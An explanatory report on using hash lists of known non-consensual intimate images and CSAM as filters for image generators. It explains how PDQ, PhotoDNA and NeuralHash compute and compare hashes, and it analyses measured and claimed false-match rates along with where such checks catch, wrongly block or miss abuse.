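# Matching known non-consensual intimate images by perceptual hash as a filter for image generators: what it catches, wrongly blocks and misses

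## Hash lists of intimate images and the points where an image generator could check them

A hash list is a database of digital fingerprints of known abusive pictures, without the pictures themselves. A website that holds the list can compute the fingerprint of every file a user uploads, look for the same or a similar fingerprint in the list, and block the file before anyone else sees it. Charities and technology companies set up these lists because people post the same abusive pictures repeatedly, sometimes for decades. Image generators, programs that produce a picture from a written description or another picture, have added a different problem because anyone can now use them to make a new sexual picture of a real person. A generator could check the same lists, but whether that would prevent much abuse depends on what the lists contain and where in the generation process the check takes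 place.

### NCII and CSAM

A non-consensual intimate image (NCII) is a nude or sexual picture of a real person, photographed or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. StopNCII.org, a free service for adult victims, defines "intimate" fairly broadly in its *FAQ*, which includes pictures of someone in underwear or in a sexual pose, as well as deepfakes (fakes that show a real person). Legal definitions can be narrower. In its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, ties its definition of intimate image abuse to the offences of sharing such a picture or threatening to share it. That definition suits a social network better than an image generator, where the harm starts when the picture is made.

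Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, regardless of consent, and most countries make it illegal even to possess. A trained analyst can therefore usually identify CSAM for a hash list by looking at it, whereas nobody can tell from a nude picture of an adult whether the person agreed to its publication.

### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) distinguishes cryptographic hash functions, which identify exact matches, from perceptual hash functions, which show whether two pictures are very similar.

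Suppose a woman photographs her dog on a beach and sends the picture to her brother through a messaging app, which compresses it. The picture looks the same on his phone, but the bytes in the file are different. The cryptographic hashes of the two files are unrelated, because changing even one bit of a file produces a completely new hash. The perceptual hashes are equal or nearly equal, because they are computed from how the picture looks, for example from its broad pattern of light and dark. If she then walks round the dog and takes a second photograph, neither kind of hash will link it to the first. Likewise, the hash of an intimate image on an abuse list cannot be used to identify the victim in a different picture.

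Perceptual hashes of the same picture can differ slightly, so a system that uses them needs a match threshold, the largest difference between hashes at which it still treats two pictures as the same.

### The lists that victims fill

The British charity SWGfL developed StopNCII with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and launched it in 2021 (SWGfL, *Two Years on From the Online Safety Act*). SWGfL's Revenge Porn Helpline runs it. According to the service's *How StopNCII.org Works*, a person who fears that someone will post an intimate picture of them selects the file on their own phone or computer. The device computes the picture's hash and sends only the hash, so the picture never leaves the device. The person receives a case number, which they can use with a PIN to follow or withdraw the case. Participating companies then look for matches on their own services and remove those that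 break their rules on intimate images.

According to the service's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, the submitter must be the person in the picture, must be an adult now and have been one when the picture was taken, must still have the file, and must appear in it nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act. Nobody can submit for someone else, but only one person in a picture of two needs to submit it. Deepfakes are eligible on the same terms. Having the file is probably the hardest condition for victims of deepfakes to meet, because they may hear that a fake is circulating in a chat group they cannot see and have no copy to hash.

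For photographs, StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA, perceptual hash functions from Meta and Microsoft. For videos it uses MD5, a cryptographic hash function that can find only exact copies of a listed video. SWGfL warns in the *FAQ* that a photograph's hash may also fail to match after someone crops the picture or adds a filter, and advises victims to hash the edited version separately. It also advises them to hash a few stills from any video. The service does not cover encrypted messages, and it works only on platforms that have joined, including those of Meta, TikTok and Microsoft.

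StopNCII was protecting 2 million images, 97% more than a year earlier, and had supported over 785,000 cases at the last published count on 26 November 2025, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). That is about two and a half images per case.

People of any age can use a separate service, Take It Down, for intimate pictures of themselves taken when they were under 18. It is run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, and opened at the end of December 2022, according to Indiana's state government in *Take It Down Initiative*. (The service shares its name with the US Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove NCII within 48 hours of a request.) As with StopNCII, the hash is computed on the user's device and the picture stays there. NCMEC tells users in *Take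 It Down* to submit only files they already have, and never to download a copy for the purpose. It adds the hash to a list and shares the list with platforms that have agreed to use it to scan their public or unencrypted services.

NCMEC explains that it cannot tell Take It Down users whether a platform has found their picture, because the service is anonymous. StopNCII users can look up their case. Take It Down users also have to remember what they submitted, because a platform may block their account if they later post the picture themselves. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the service received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering more than 273,000 images and videos.

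### The lists that analysts fill

NCMEC also keeps a much larger list of CSAM, which the public cannot add to directly. The material reaches NCMEC through its reporting system, the CyberTipline, which received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Nearly all came from online companies, which US law requires to report suspected CSAM they become aware of; about 170,000 came from the public. Analysts review each image or video at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM before its hash goes on the list. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to receive them.

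The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, began hashing in 2015. At the end of 2025 its list held 3,224,085 hashes, 3,049,074 of images and the rest of videos, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. Some of the pictures come from IWF analysts, who search for abuse material and follow up reports, and others from the British government's Child Abuse Image Database. An assessor views and grades each picture, and a second team checks the grading. In 2025 the assessors reviewed 514,831 images and videos and added 317,101 new ones. Fifty-four IWF member organisations subscribed to the list that year.

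Judging age is harder than recognising abuse, because a seventeen-year-old can look like an adult. IWF analysts therefore often need outside proof of age, from the police or a child reporting service, before they can hash a picture of an older teenager (IWF, 2026). One source of proof is Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline for under-18s in Britain. It offers much the same help as Take It Down, except that IWF analysts assess what the young person sends in. In 2025 they received 1,894 submissions and acted on 1,175. The other 719 were not necessarily all mistakes, but a service that receives hashes without seeing the pictures has no comparable review stage.

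### Verified and unverified hashes

Ofcom's draft amendments distinguish verified hashes from unverified ones. A hash is verified if, by the time it entered the database, somebody had determined that its source picture was intimate image abuse. Ofcom wrote the definition for adult images, but it can easily be applied to other images too. The CSAM lists of NCMEC and the IWF consist of verified hashes, while an entry that a victim makes in StopNCII or Take It Down rests on the submitter's word.

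This drawback comes from a privacy rule that many victims would not give up. Someone whose ex-partner is threatening to publish a picture of them is unlikely to want to send it to a stranger for inspection. Inspection would also settle less than it does for CSAM. An analyst could confirm that the file shows a naked adult and not, say, a company's logo, but would still depend on the submitter's word about consent. SWGfL is nonetheless planning a system for reporting, verifying and removing NCII, which would also cover synthetic images and in which trusted charities abroad could take part.

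In the meantime, platforms have to make up for the missing inspection. Under Ofcom's measure, a platform should treat its first match with an unverified hash as grounds for suspicion and review the picture. It may remove later matches with the same hash without review if it has enough confidence in its system. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) adds that unverified hashes generally call for more human review because they raise the risk of false positives.

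If a moderator opens a picture matched by perceptual hash and finds a photograph of a sand dune, the list entry may be wrong, or it may be a correct hash of an intimate picture that resembles the dune. Ofcom says the platform should count the moderator's finding against the entry only if it reasonably believes that the picture's hash and the listed hash are identical. Otherwise, the platform should leave the entry in place unless it has another reason to think the entry is wrong.

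### Three places for a check inside a generator

The lists were made to check uploads to platforms. When someone tries to post an existing abusive file, the platform compares it with the list. Hash matching works well there because so much abusive material is repeated that a single entry can block many uploads. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025, only 48% were unique, and pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) likewise describes the aim as detecting images that people have shared without consent and reducing their spread.

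The developer of an image generator first gathers a very large collection of pictures, usually with captions and often from the web. The developer uses them to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it can produce pictures that fit a description, and then offers the model as a service. A user types a request and may attach a picture to alter, and the service displays the new picture that the model computes. The developer could check pictures against a hash list at three points.

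**The training-data scan** takes place before training. The developer hashes every picture in the collection, compares the hashes with the list and deletes the matches, so the model never learns from those files. Developers already search training data for CSAM on a large scale. In 2025, Amazon's AI services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports of suspected CSAM in training datasets. The training-data scan is the only one of the three checks that affects the model itself. The other two are part of the service around the model, so they are absent when someone downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) and runs it on a private computer.

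A scan also catches only pictures that are on the list when it runs. StopNCII's list nearly doubled in the year to November 2025, so a developer who scanned a collection at the start of that year would have checked it against about half of the entries on the list at the end. To exclude pictures listed later, the developer would have to scan the collection again and retrain the model.

**The input check** runs when a user uploads a picture for editing. It closely resembles the platform's check, since in both cases a user submits an existing file. It would apply to a form of abuse that NCMEC has documented, in which offenders use AI to turn existing abuse images of known victims into new ones. It applies much less to nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Users of these tools upload a picture of a clothed person, perhaps from a school website or a social media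 profile, and StopNCII's rules exclude such pictures from the list. SWGfL also declines other harmful but non-intimate pictures, including those that are sensitive only within a particular culture. According to IWF analysts, nudifying apps can now produce sexual videos of anyone who has a publicly available image. Most people have such an image, and very few of these images could qualify for a hash list.

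**The output check** runs after the model has finished and before the user sees the result. The service hashes the new picture and withholds it if the hash matches one on the list. Apart from coincidence, a match can happen in two main ways. The user may have uploaded a listed picture and asked for a change so small that the result still resembles it, or the model may have reproduced a near-copy of a picture from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. Hash matching only checks whether a picture resembles one on the list, so a new and entirely explicit fake passes if nothing listed is like it. A classifier, which is a model that judges what a picture shows, can flag nudity in new pictures.

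Unverified hashes are also harder for a generator to act on than for a platform. A platform can hold back a post, or take it down, while a moderator reviews the match. Users of a generator expect a picture within seconds, so in practice the operator would have to either refuse immediately because of an entry nobody has inspected, or deliver the picture and review it later. This is hardly a problem when scanning training data, because a developer loses almost nothing by wrongly deleting a few harmless pictures from a collection of many millions.

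Ofcom's measure applies to pictures that users generate on a service, as well as those they upload or share, if the service communicates them publicly and other people in Britain may come across them. SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* reports that Ofcom has since introduced the measure. It could cover a generator built into a social network with a public feed of results, but it does not cover a picture that one person makes and sees in private.

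Whatever the rules, a hash list can contain only existing pictures that someone has found or submitted. Generators normally produce new pictures, and two runs of the same request usually give different pictures with different hashes. A deepfake can be listed once somebody has made it and the person it shows has obtained a copy. Platforms can then block reposts, which helps the victim considerably, but the generator has already produced the image. A hash check inside a generator can therefore prevent abuse only where a listed picture appears in the training data, in a user's upload or, as a near-copy, in the output. How often that happens, and how reliably a match would reveal it, has to be measured.

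## How a perceptual hash decides that two pictures match

Perceptual hash functions keep the broad layout of a picture and discard the detail. Ofcom illustrates this with a toy function that turns a photograph grey, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the brightness within each square. The hash is a string of 25 digits, with a 1 for each square brighter than the average of all the squares and a 0 for each darker one.

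Real perceptual hash functions are more elaborate, and Ofcom sorts them into three families. Some, such as PhotoDNA, cut the picture into squares as the toy function does. Others, such as PDQ, break it down into waves, and a third group, which includes NeuralHash, runs it through a neural network. PDQ is the easiest to follow because its code is public.

### PDQ step by step

Meta, then called Facebook, released PDQ as free software with *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). Programmers have since rewritten it in several languages. One version, *pdq* (2026) by a developer called MatthewSH, lists these steps:

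1. The program shrinks the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. It discards the colours and keeps only the brightness of each pixel. Green contributes 59% of the brightness, red 30% and blue 11%, according to the code of another version, *pdq hasher.go*.
3. It blurs the picture by averaging neighbouring values, and shrinks the result to 64 × 64 values. If the picture was 512 pixels square, each value now stands for a block of 8 × 8 pixels.
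4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which converts the 4,096 brightness values into the strengths of 4,096 wave patterns.
5. It keeps a 16 × 16 block of these strengths, those of the slowest waves, and drops the rest.
6. It finds the median of the 256 strengths, and writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

Any grid of brightness values can be written as a sum of wave patterns, and the transform in step 4 measures the strength of each one. Slow waves describe broad changes, such as a sky that is lighter than the ground. Fast waves describe fine texture, such as grass or hair. Saving a photograph at lower quality mostly disturbs the fine texture, which PDQ discards, so the hash barely changes. Raising the contrast multiplies all the strengths and their median by roughly the same factor, so few bits change in that case too.

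The result is usually written as 64 letters and digits, each standing for four bits. Meta's *Python Library for Signal Exchange*, a program that can download the lists of NCMEC and StopNCII, gives an example that starts with f8f8f0ce. The full hash has 128 ones and 128 zeros in its bits, because half of the strengths lie above the median.

The median rule produces this even split from almost any picture, including a photograph of a blank wall. The waves in such a photograph are so weak that noise determines which ones are above the median, so a second photograph of the same wall could have a quite different hash. PDQ therefore also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, calculated from the changes in brightness across the 64 × 64 grid. Meta's documentation, which *pdq* quotes, recommends discarding hashes with a score of 49 or lower. Nobody can calculate the score from the hash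 alone, so a service that receives only hashes, like StopNCII, has to rely on the submitter's device to reject pictures that are too plain.

### Hamming distance

Programs compare PDQ hashes by their Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Take two hashes of 8 bits:

10110010
10010011

The two hashes differ in the third and eighth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2, or a quarter of their bits. In a 256-bit PDQ hash, a quarter would be 64 bits, far too many for a match. The threshold in Meta's documentation, as quoted in *pdq*, is 31 differing bits, or about 12%.

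*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by Australian police and university researchers, gives Facebook's threshold as 30. The discrepancy makes almost no difference, because two hashes with 128 ones each can differ only in an even number of places. Each 1 found only in the first hash must be balanced by a 1 found only in the second. (The toy hashes, with four ones each, show the same thing.) When Dalins and colleagues converted police pictures to other file formats, about 95% of the hashes did not change, 5% changed by 2 bits and none changed by 1.

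### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009 and has never published the exact algorithm. In outline, PhotoDNA cuts the picture into squares and records how sharply the brightness changes within each, which gives a rough record of where the edges lie. The resulting hash is 144 numbers from 0 to 255, or 1,152 bits.

Two such numbers can differ by a little or a lot, so the distance has to reflect the size of each difference. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, describe two ways to do this. The L1 distance is the sum of the differences, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two hashes were (10, 50, 90) and (13, 46, 90), the differences would be 3, 4 and 0, so the L1 distance would be 7 and the L2 distance would be 5. Microsoft has not disclosed which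 distance or threshold it uses, but researchers have worked with L2 thresholds of 150 and 175. An L2 distance of 150, spread evenly over the 144 numbers, is a difference of 12.5 in each.

Apple presented NeuralHash in 2021 as part of a plan to find known CSAM among photos stored in iCloud, but withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security. A neural network, trained to produce similar outputs for pictures that look alike, turns the picture into a list of numbers. A fixed matrix turns that list into 96 new numbers, and the sign of each gives one bit. A NeuralHash bit is much harder to interpret than a PDQ bit, which corresponds to a particular wave pattern.

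### Layout, identity and consent

Because these functions compare only layout, they can match pictures of different things and miss a second picture of the same thing. Ofcom notes that two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match. Likewise, a photograph of a stranger with the same pose, framing and light as a listed nude could have a hash closer to the listed one than a new fake of the victim in another pose would.

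A nudified picture may keep the pose, framing and background of the clothed photograph it was made from. If the victim adds the fake to the hash list, the clothed photograph might match it too, depending on how much the tool changed the brightness pattern. On a social network this match would be a mistake, and it could block the victim's own holiday picture. In a generator's input check it could be useful, because it would stop people from uploading the same photograph to make another fake.

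Consent does not affect the hash. A photograph sold to subscribers has the same hash as the copy that one of them leaks, so no threshold could separate the two.

### What the threshold trades

How much a picture's hash changes depends on how the picture is altered. According to the documentation of *pdqhash 0.1.1*, another version of PDQ, edits that preserve the picture's overall structure change the hash less than edits that move its pixels or change large areas. In an example from Cole (2026), *Similarity at scale*, a picture's PDQ hash changes by 2 bits after heavy compression, 10 after shrinking, 14 after the addition of noise and 18 after a slight crop. The hash of an entirely different picture differs from the original's by 120 bits.

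For these few pictures, any threshold from 18 to 119 would give perfect results. Among millions of pictures, some altered copies are much further from their originals, and some unrelated pairs are much closer together. Once these distances overlap, no threshold can separate the two groups, and lowering it misses more altered copies while raising it wrongly matches more unrelated pictures.

*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used a looser threshold to recognise more heavily altered pictures. It counted two pictures as a match if up to 32.5% of their PDQ bits differed, or about 83 bits, even though 1% of harmless pictures would then match. That error rate might be tolerable when scanning training data, but a public service that refused one harmless upload in a hundred would soon annoy its users.

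### If every bit were a coin toss

At the recommended threshold, PDQ looks almost infallible on paper. Assume that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that no bit tells you anything about another. Comparing two unrelated pictures is then like tossing 256 coins, and a false match is like getting 31 heads or fewer. The probability is the number of ways to choose at most 31 positions out of 256, divided by the number of possible outcomes:

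[C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256,31)] / 2^256

Here C(256,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions. The sum in the brackets is about 2^132.8, so the probability is about 2^−123, or 8 in 10^38. (If each hash must have exactly 128 ones, it is slightly smaller still, about 2^−125.)

Most pairs of real photographs behave much like this. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The PDQ distances averaged exactly half the bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2 bits, compared with 8 for ideal coin flips.

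False matches come from the extreme tail of the distribution. A distance of 31 bits is 12 standard deviations below the average, and a distribution can look ideal in the middle and be quite wrong that far out, so the average and spread reveal very little about pairs this close. In 50 million pairs of ideal hashes, the closest would typically differ by about 84 bits. McKeown and Buchanan's closest pair differed by 10. They had removed only files that were identical byte for byte, so this pair may well be two copies of the same photograph, and therefore a correct match.

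Real pictures don't fit the coin-toss assumption because people compose them in similar ways. A portrait usually has a face near the middle, against a plainer background. Portraits therefore tend to share their slow waves, and with them some of their bits. Dalins and colleagues calculated how often each PDQ bit was 1 in several collections, and found the clearest biases in the collection of child abuse images. They suggest that any genre has typical features, as passport photographs do. The biases were smaller when they pooled the collections. Similar biases may appear in a list of intimate images and in the pictures that people upload to a nudification tool, since each is also a genre.

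Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash on 30,000 pictures without people and 30,000 celebrity portraits. Each of the hash's 96 bits was 1 in between 35% and 65% of the pictures without people, but 30 bits fell outside that range for the portraits. If a bit is 1 with probability p, two pictures agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% for a bit that is 1 in half of pictures, but 68% for one that is 1 in 80% of them. If the bits were independent, the chance that two portraits have the same hash would be the product of the 96 probabilities. Their results imply a chance of about 2^−86, compared with 2^−96 if every bit were 1 half the time.

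The bits are not independent, though. Two independent bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 should have the same value in about half of all pictures. In the portraits, 14% of the pairs of bits had the same value less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% in the pictures without people. When bits are correlated, two hashes that agree on one bit are more likely to agree on others, so the chance of a false match can be far higher than 2^−86.

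### From one pair to a whole list

A generator that consults a hash list compares every picture with every entry. The number of false matches to expect is:

pictures checked × hashes on the list × probability of a false match per pair

A generator that checks a million uploads against a list of two million hashes, about the size of StopNCII's, compares two trillion pairs. If the probability of a false match were the ideal 2^−123 for each pair, the operator would never see one, but at one in a billion there would be 2,000.

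The rule also shows why a false-match rate is hard to interpret unless we know whether it is per pair of pictures or per picture checked against a whole list. The European Commission reported in 2023 that testing put PhotoDNA's rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this number to a 2019 report in which Farid did not explain how to calculate it. If the rate is per pair, up to about one picture in 4,100 would falsely match a list as long as NCMEC's, which has 12.1 million hashes. If it is per picture checked against a whole list, a platform would expect at most one false match for every 50 billion pictures it checked.

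To put a realistic number into the rule, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel work out an effective hash length. This is the number of independent, even bits that would produce as many false matches as the real function did. Suppose a collection holds N pictures and an ideal hash has n bits. Each picture has about N chances to collide with another, each with probability 2^−n, so a fraction N/2^n of the pictures should be involved in a false match. If q pictures actually are, then q/N ≈ N/2^n, which gives:

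n ≈ log2(N² / q)

Their collection had about 198,000 distinct portraits, and 24 of them shared a NeuralHash with a picture that looked different. That makes N²/q about 1.6 billion, so n is just under 31. By this measure, NeuralHash's 96 bits distinguish portraits no better than 31 independent, unbiased bits would. The biases account for about ten of the roughly 65 lost bits, so dependence between bits must account for most of the rest.

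The table gives their results for portraits. The last column applies the scaling rule to a million uploads and two million list entries.

| Function and threshold | Bits in the hash | Effective length | False matches to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical hashes only | 96 | 30.7 | about 1,100 |
| PhotoDNA, L2 distance up to 150 | 1,152 | 34.2 | about 100 |
| PhotoDNA, L2 distance up to 175 | 1,152 | 29.2 | about 3,200 |

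These are probably overestimates for an ordinary mix of uploads, because they assume that every upload and every listed picture resembles a celebrity portrait, and such portraits are unusually alike. The PhotoDNA result at 150 is also based on a single pair of pictures, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. The comparison between the two PhotoDNA thresholds is more useful, since loosening the threshold modestly removes five effective bits, and each lost bit doubles the number of false matches.

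A hash's effective length therefore depends on the function, the threshold and how alike the pictures are, which varies with the kind of picture. Nobody can calculate it from the algorithm alone. For pictures without people, there were no false matches in the same experiments.

The scaling rule gives an average, but false matches may be spread unevenly over the list. An entry with a very common layout might cause hundreds while most entries cause none. An operator could remove such an entry or review its matches by hand, which would help more than tightening the threshold for the whole list.

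PDQ software can compute the hashes of a picture's rotated and mirrored versions, eight in all, with little extra computation. This lets a platform recognise copies that someone has rotated or flipped, but checking all eight also gives unrelated pictures roughly eight times as many chances to match.

At a fixed threshold, a longer list produces more false matches but not more missed ones, because an altered copy has to match only the entry for its original. An operator whose list doubles can keep the threshold and expect twice as many false matches, or lower it and miss more altered copies. How many more depends on how people alter pictures before uploading them, which the operator cannot learn by analysing the algorithm.

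## False matches measured on ordinary pictures

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel based their effective hash lengths on counts of observed false matches. They used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They chose faces because abuse pictures often contain them and people keep many on their phones. They compared the hash of every portrait with that of every other, about 20 billion pairs, and examined the matches. They counted a match as correct if the photographs were identical or nearly so, and as a false collision if they were visibly different. They treated doubtful pairs as correct matches, so their totals for false collisions are if anything slightly low.

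They also tested an equally large collection of pictures without people and four blurred versions of the portraits, because offenders may blur faces to avoid identification. For NeuralHash, only identical hashes counted as a match.

| Function | Pictures | False collisions | Pictures involved | Effective length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Without people | 0 | 0 | – |
| NeuralHash | Portraits, unblurred | 12 | 24 | 30.7 |
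| NeuralHash | Portraits, lightly blurred | 12 | 25 | 30.6 |
| NeuralHash | Portraits, only the face blurred | 6 | 12 | 31.9 |
| NeuralHash | Portraits, moderately blurred | 126 | 260 | 27.2 |
| NeuralHash | Portraits, heavily blurred | 270 | 588 | 26.0 |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | Portraits, unblurred | 1 | 2 | 34.2 |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | Portraits, unblurred | 32 | 64 | 29.2 |

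An ideal 96-bit hash function would be expected to produce its first collision after about 280 trillion pictures. NeuralHash produced one after about 70,000 portraits, or 3,100 heavily blurred ones. Heavy blurring removes most of what distinguishes one portrait from another and leaves the layout they share. In the heavily blurred set, 61 of the 96 bits were clearly skewed toward 0 or 1, compared with 30 in the unblurred set, and there were two cases of five different pictures sharing a hash. Blurring also increased PhotoDNA's false collisions, but the published counts cover only unblurred portraits.

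Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their NeuralHash results. The PhotoDNA results came from leaked code, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who have discussed them with Microsoft, confirm that the results hold for the version now in use. The researchers also tested a newer NeuralHash, which Apple began shipping around the end of 2023. It produced 12 false collisions on unblurred portraits, as before, and more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones.

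### One error in 50 billion

The false match rate usually given for PhotoDNA is far lower, at 1 in 50 billion. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) repeats this figure and still cites only Farid's testimony to the US Congress. In that testimony, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), Farid called it an "expected error rate" and described no test.

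Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found the figure of one wrongly labelled picture in 50 billion in a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. The list set this as the maximum rate and also required the technology to recognise at least 99% of abuse pictures. In the SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), Farid said that any one of the requirements would have been "impossible with the technology then, and even today". People seem to have later reported the target as a result, although Farid may have had unpublished measurements.

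*PhotoDNA*, from the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC), gives a false-match rate of 1 in 10 billion. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, mentions an NCMEC study that claimed less than 1 in a trillion, but suspects that the study mixed measurement with mathematical assumptions. Ofcom is more cautious and lists "non-negligible inaccuracy" among the inherent limitations of perceptual hashing.

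The claimed rate of 1 in 50 billion could be a rate per pair of pictures. If so, the result at a distance of 150 is compatible with the claim. The effective length of 34.2 bits at that distance means one false match in about 20 billion pairs, but even if the true rate were 1 in 50 billion, an experiment of this size would find at least one false match about a third of the time. The result at 175 is not compatible with the claim, because 29.2 bits means one false match in 617 million pairs, about 80 times the claimed rate.

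The 2008 requirement, however, was about individual pictures. On that reading, PhotoDNA falls far short at either threshold, at least for portraits. A portrait checked against a list of 2 million others would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match at a threshold of 150, and 1 in 300 at 175. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel similarly estimate that, in a collection of 100 million portraits, 0.51% would collide with another at 150 and 16.1% at 175. Those percentages depend as much on the size of the collection as on PhotoDNA, so they are a poor summary of its accuracy.

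### Why an earlier test found none

Steinebach found no false matches at 150 or 175 and recommended a threshold in that range. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present their results as contradicting this, but the two experiments are easy to reconcile.

Steinebach compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses with one another, about 2 million pairs. He also compared 600 random pictures from a collection of 160,000 everyday scenes with the rest of the collection, about 96 million pairs. He found no false matches. This was the most likely result even if Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel are right, because if PhotoDNA falsely matched one pair in 617 million, as it did with the portraits at a threshold of 175, he should have expected only about 0.16 false matches in total. Steinebach calls his tests minimal compared with practical use and warns that a service checking billions of pictures may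 need a lower threshold.

At a looser threshold of 225, six of the cheerleader pictures (0.3%) had a false match. In the everyday collection, where he made nearly fifty times as many comparisons, the closest pair of different photographs was 221 apart, and the two seemed to come from one series taken within a short time. Similar poses therefore seem to raise the rate of false matches a good deal, although some of the cheerleader pictures may also have come from the same series.

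### PDQ

StopNCII uses PDQ as well as PhotoDNA, and there is less evidence on PDQ. McKeown and Buchanan compared 50 million pairs, which is too few to measure a false-match rate this low. A function as prone to false matches as PhotoDNA at 175 would probably have produced none in that many pairs. Their closest pair may have been a correct match.

They also looked for identical hashes among all one million of their Flickr photographs. No PDQ hash belonged to more than five pictures, whereas a simpler function based on colours produced three hashes that were each shared by more than 20,000. PDQ evidently avoids failures on that scale, but counting identical hashes does not show how many different pictures have hashes within 31 bits of each other.

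The 1% rate from the physical surveillance experiment does not help much either, because its threshold was far looser. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, earlier work found weaknesses in PDQ similar to NeuralHash's but less severe, though they give no rate. Anyone could measure the false-match rate for portraits by running PDQ on CelebA and checking the matches by eye. The code and the pictures are both public, and the work would probably take a few days.

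### Ten million pictures a day

Suppose a service generates 10 million pictures a day and compares each with a list of 2 million hashes, about the length of StopNCII's. That makes 20 trillion comparisons a day. The service would get about 1,000 false matches a day at 34.2 effective bits, and about 32,000 at 29.2.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it applies PhotoDNA's results on celebrity portraits to generated pictures and a list of intimate ones. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that CelebA is narrow. It mostly shows faces from the front with little background, and more than 70% of the pictures are of white people. The two researchers asked organisations that hold CSAM to help them test real abuse pictures, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

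An ordinary mix of pictures probably produces far fewer false matches than celebrity portraits do. Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million pictures that were not CSAM and found three false matches with its list, according to *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* on the blog Educated Guesswork. At the rate measured for celebrity portraits, even a list of 100,000 hashes would have produced about 5,700 false matches.

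Microsoft's traffic also suggests that its false match rate is lower than one in 20 billion pairs in practice. According to the European Commission, Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM. If the one in 20 billion rate applied to all of them, and Microsoft's list were as long as NCMEC's, there would have been nearly 6 million false matches, more than 200 for every item identified as CSAM. Microsoft does not publish its threshold or how many matches its reviewers rejected, but it is hard to believe that it would run a system with so many false matches.

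These results do not bring the expected number of false matches for a generator down to zero. The test on pictures without people found no false matches, but it was too small to rule out a rate of up to about one in 7 billion pairs. At that rate, the imaginary service would still have some 3,000 false matches a day. A service that mostly makes landscapes and logos would probably have very few, while one that mostly makes pictures of single people in conventional poses could have a rate much closer to the one measured on portraits.

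### Waiting for several matches

An operator can tolerate a high rate of false matches per picture if it acts only after several matches. Apple planned to flag an account only after 30 pictures matched. It chose that threshold by assuming a false-match rate of one in a million, more than thirty times the rate it had measured, and calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion.

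If false matches are independent and occur at a rate of one in a million photos, a person with 100,000 photos has about a 10% chance of at least one false match, a 0.5% chance of two or more, and a negligible chance of thirty or more.

Users of image generators break the assumption that false matches are independent, because they rarely make just one picture. They ask for a portrait, change the hair or the light and try again, and the layout may stay much the same. If the first version falsely matches a listed hash, the next twenty may well match it too. Counting how many different list entries are matched, instead of the total number of matches, would help with this.

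The other difficulty is that Apple was looking for people with collections of abuse pictures. A victim who submits one picture to StopNCII wants that picture blocked, and a rule that requires 30 matches would let it through 29 times. Waiting for more matches makes much more sense before suspending an account than before refusing a picture.

### What Meta's 0.12% measures

Human review is the other usual way to handle false matches, and companies that use it report low error rates. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) covers private Messenger and Instagram messages that involved EU users and were not end-to-end encrypted. In 2024, Meta acted on about 1.5 million pictures and videos that its matching system had flagged as CSAM. Users appealed about 76,900 of these decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800. Meta divides the reversals by all the items it acted on to get an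 error rate of 0.12%, down from 0.32% the year before.

That is the share of Meta's actions that it reversed after an appeal. It leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, and people may be reluctant to appeal when a company has accused them of sharing child abuse material. Some reversals may also be due to a wrong entry on the list, which the hash function matched correctly. Meta does not say which function produced the matches, so the figure can't be used to estimate PDQ's false match rate.

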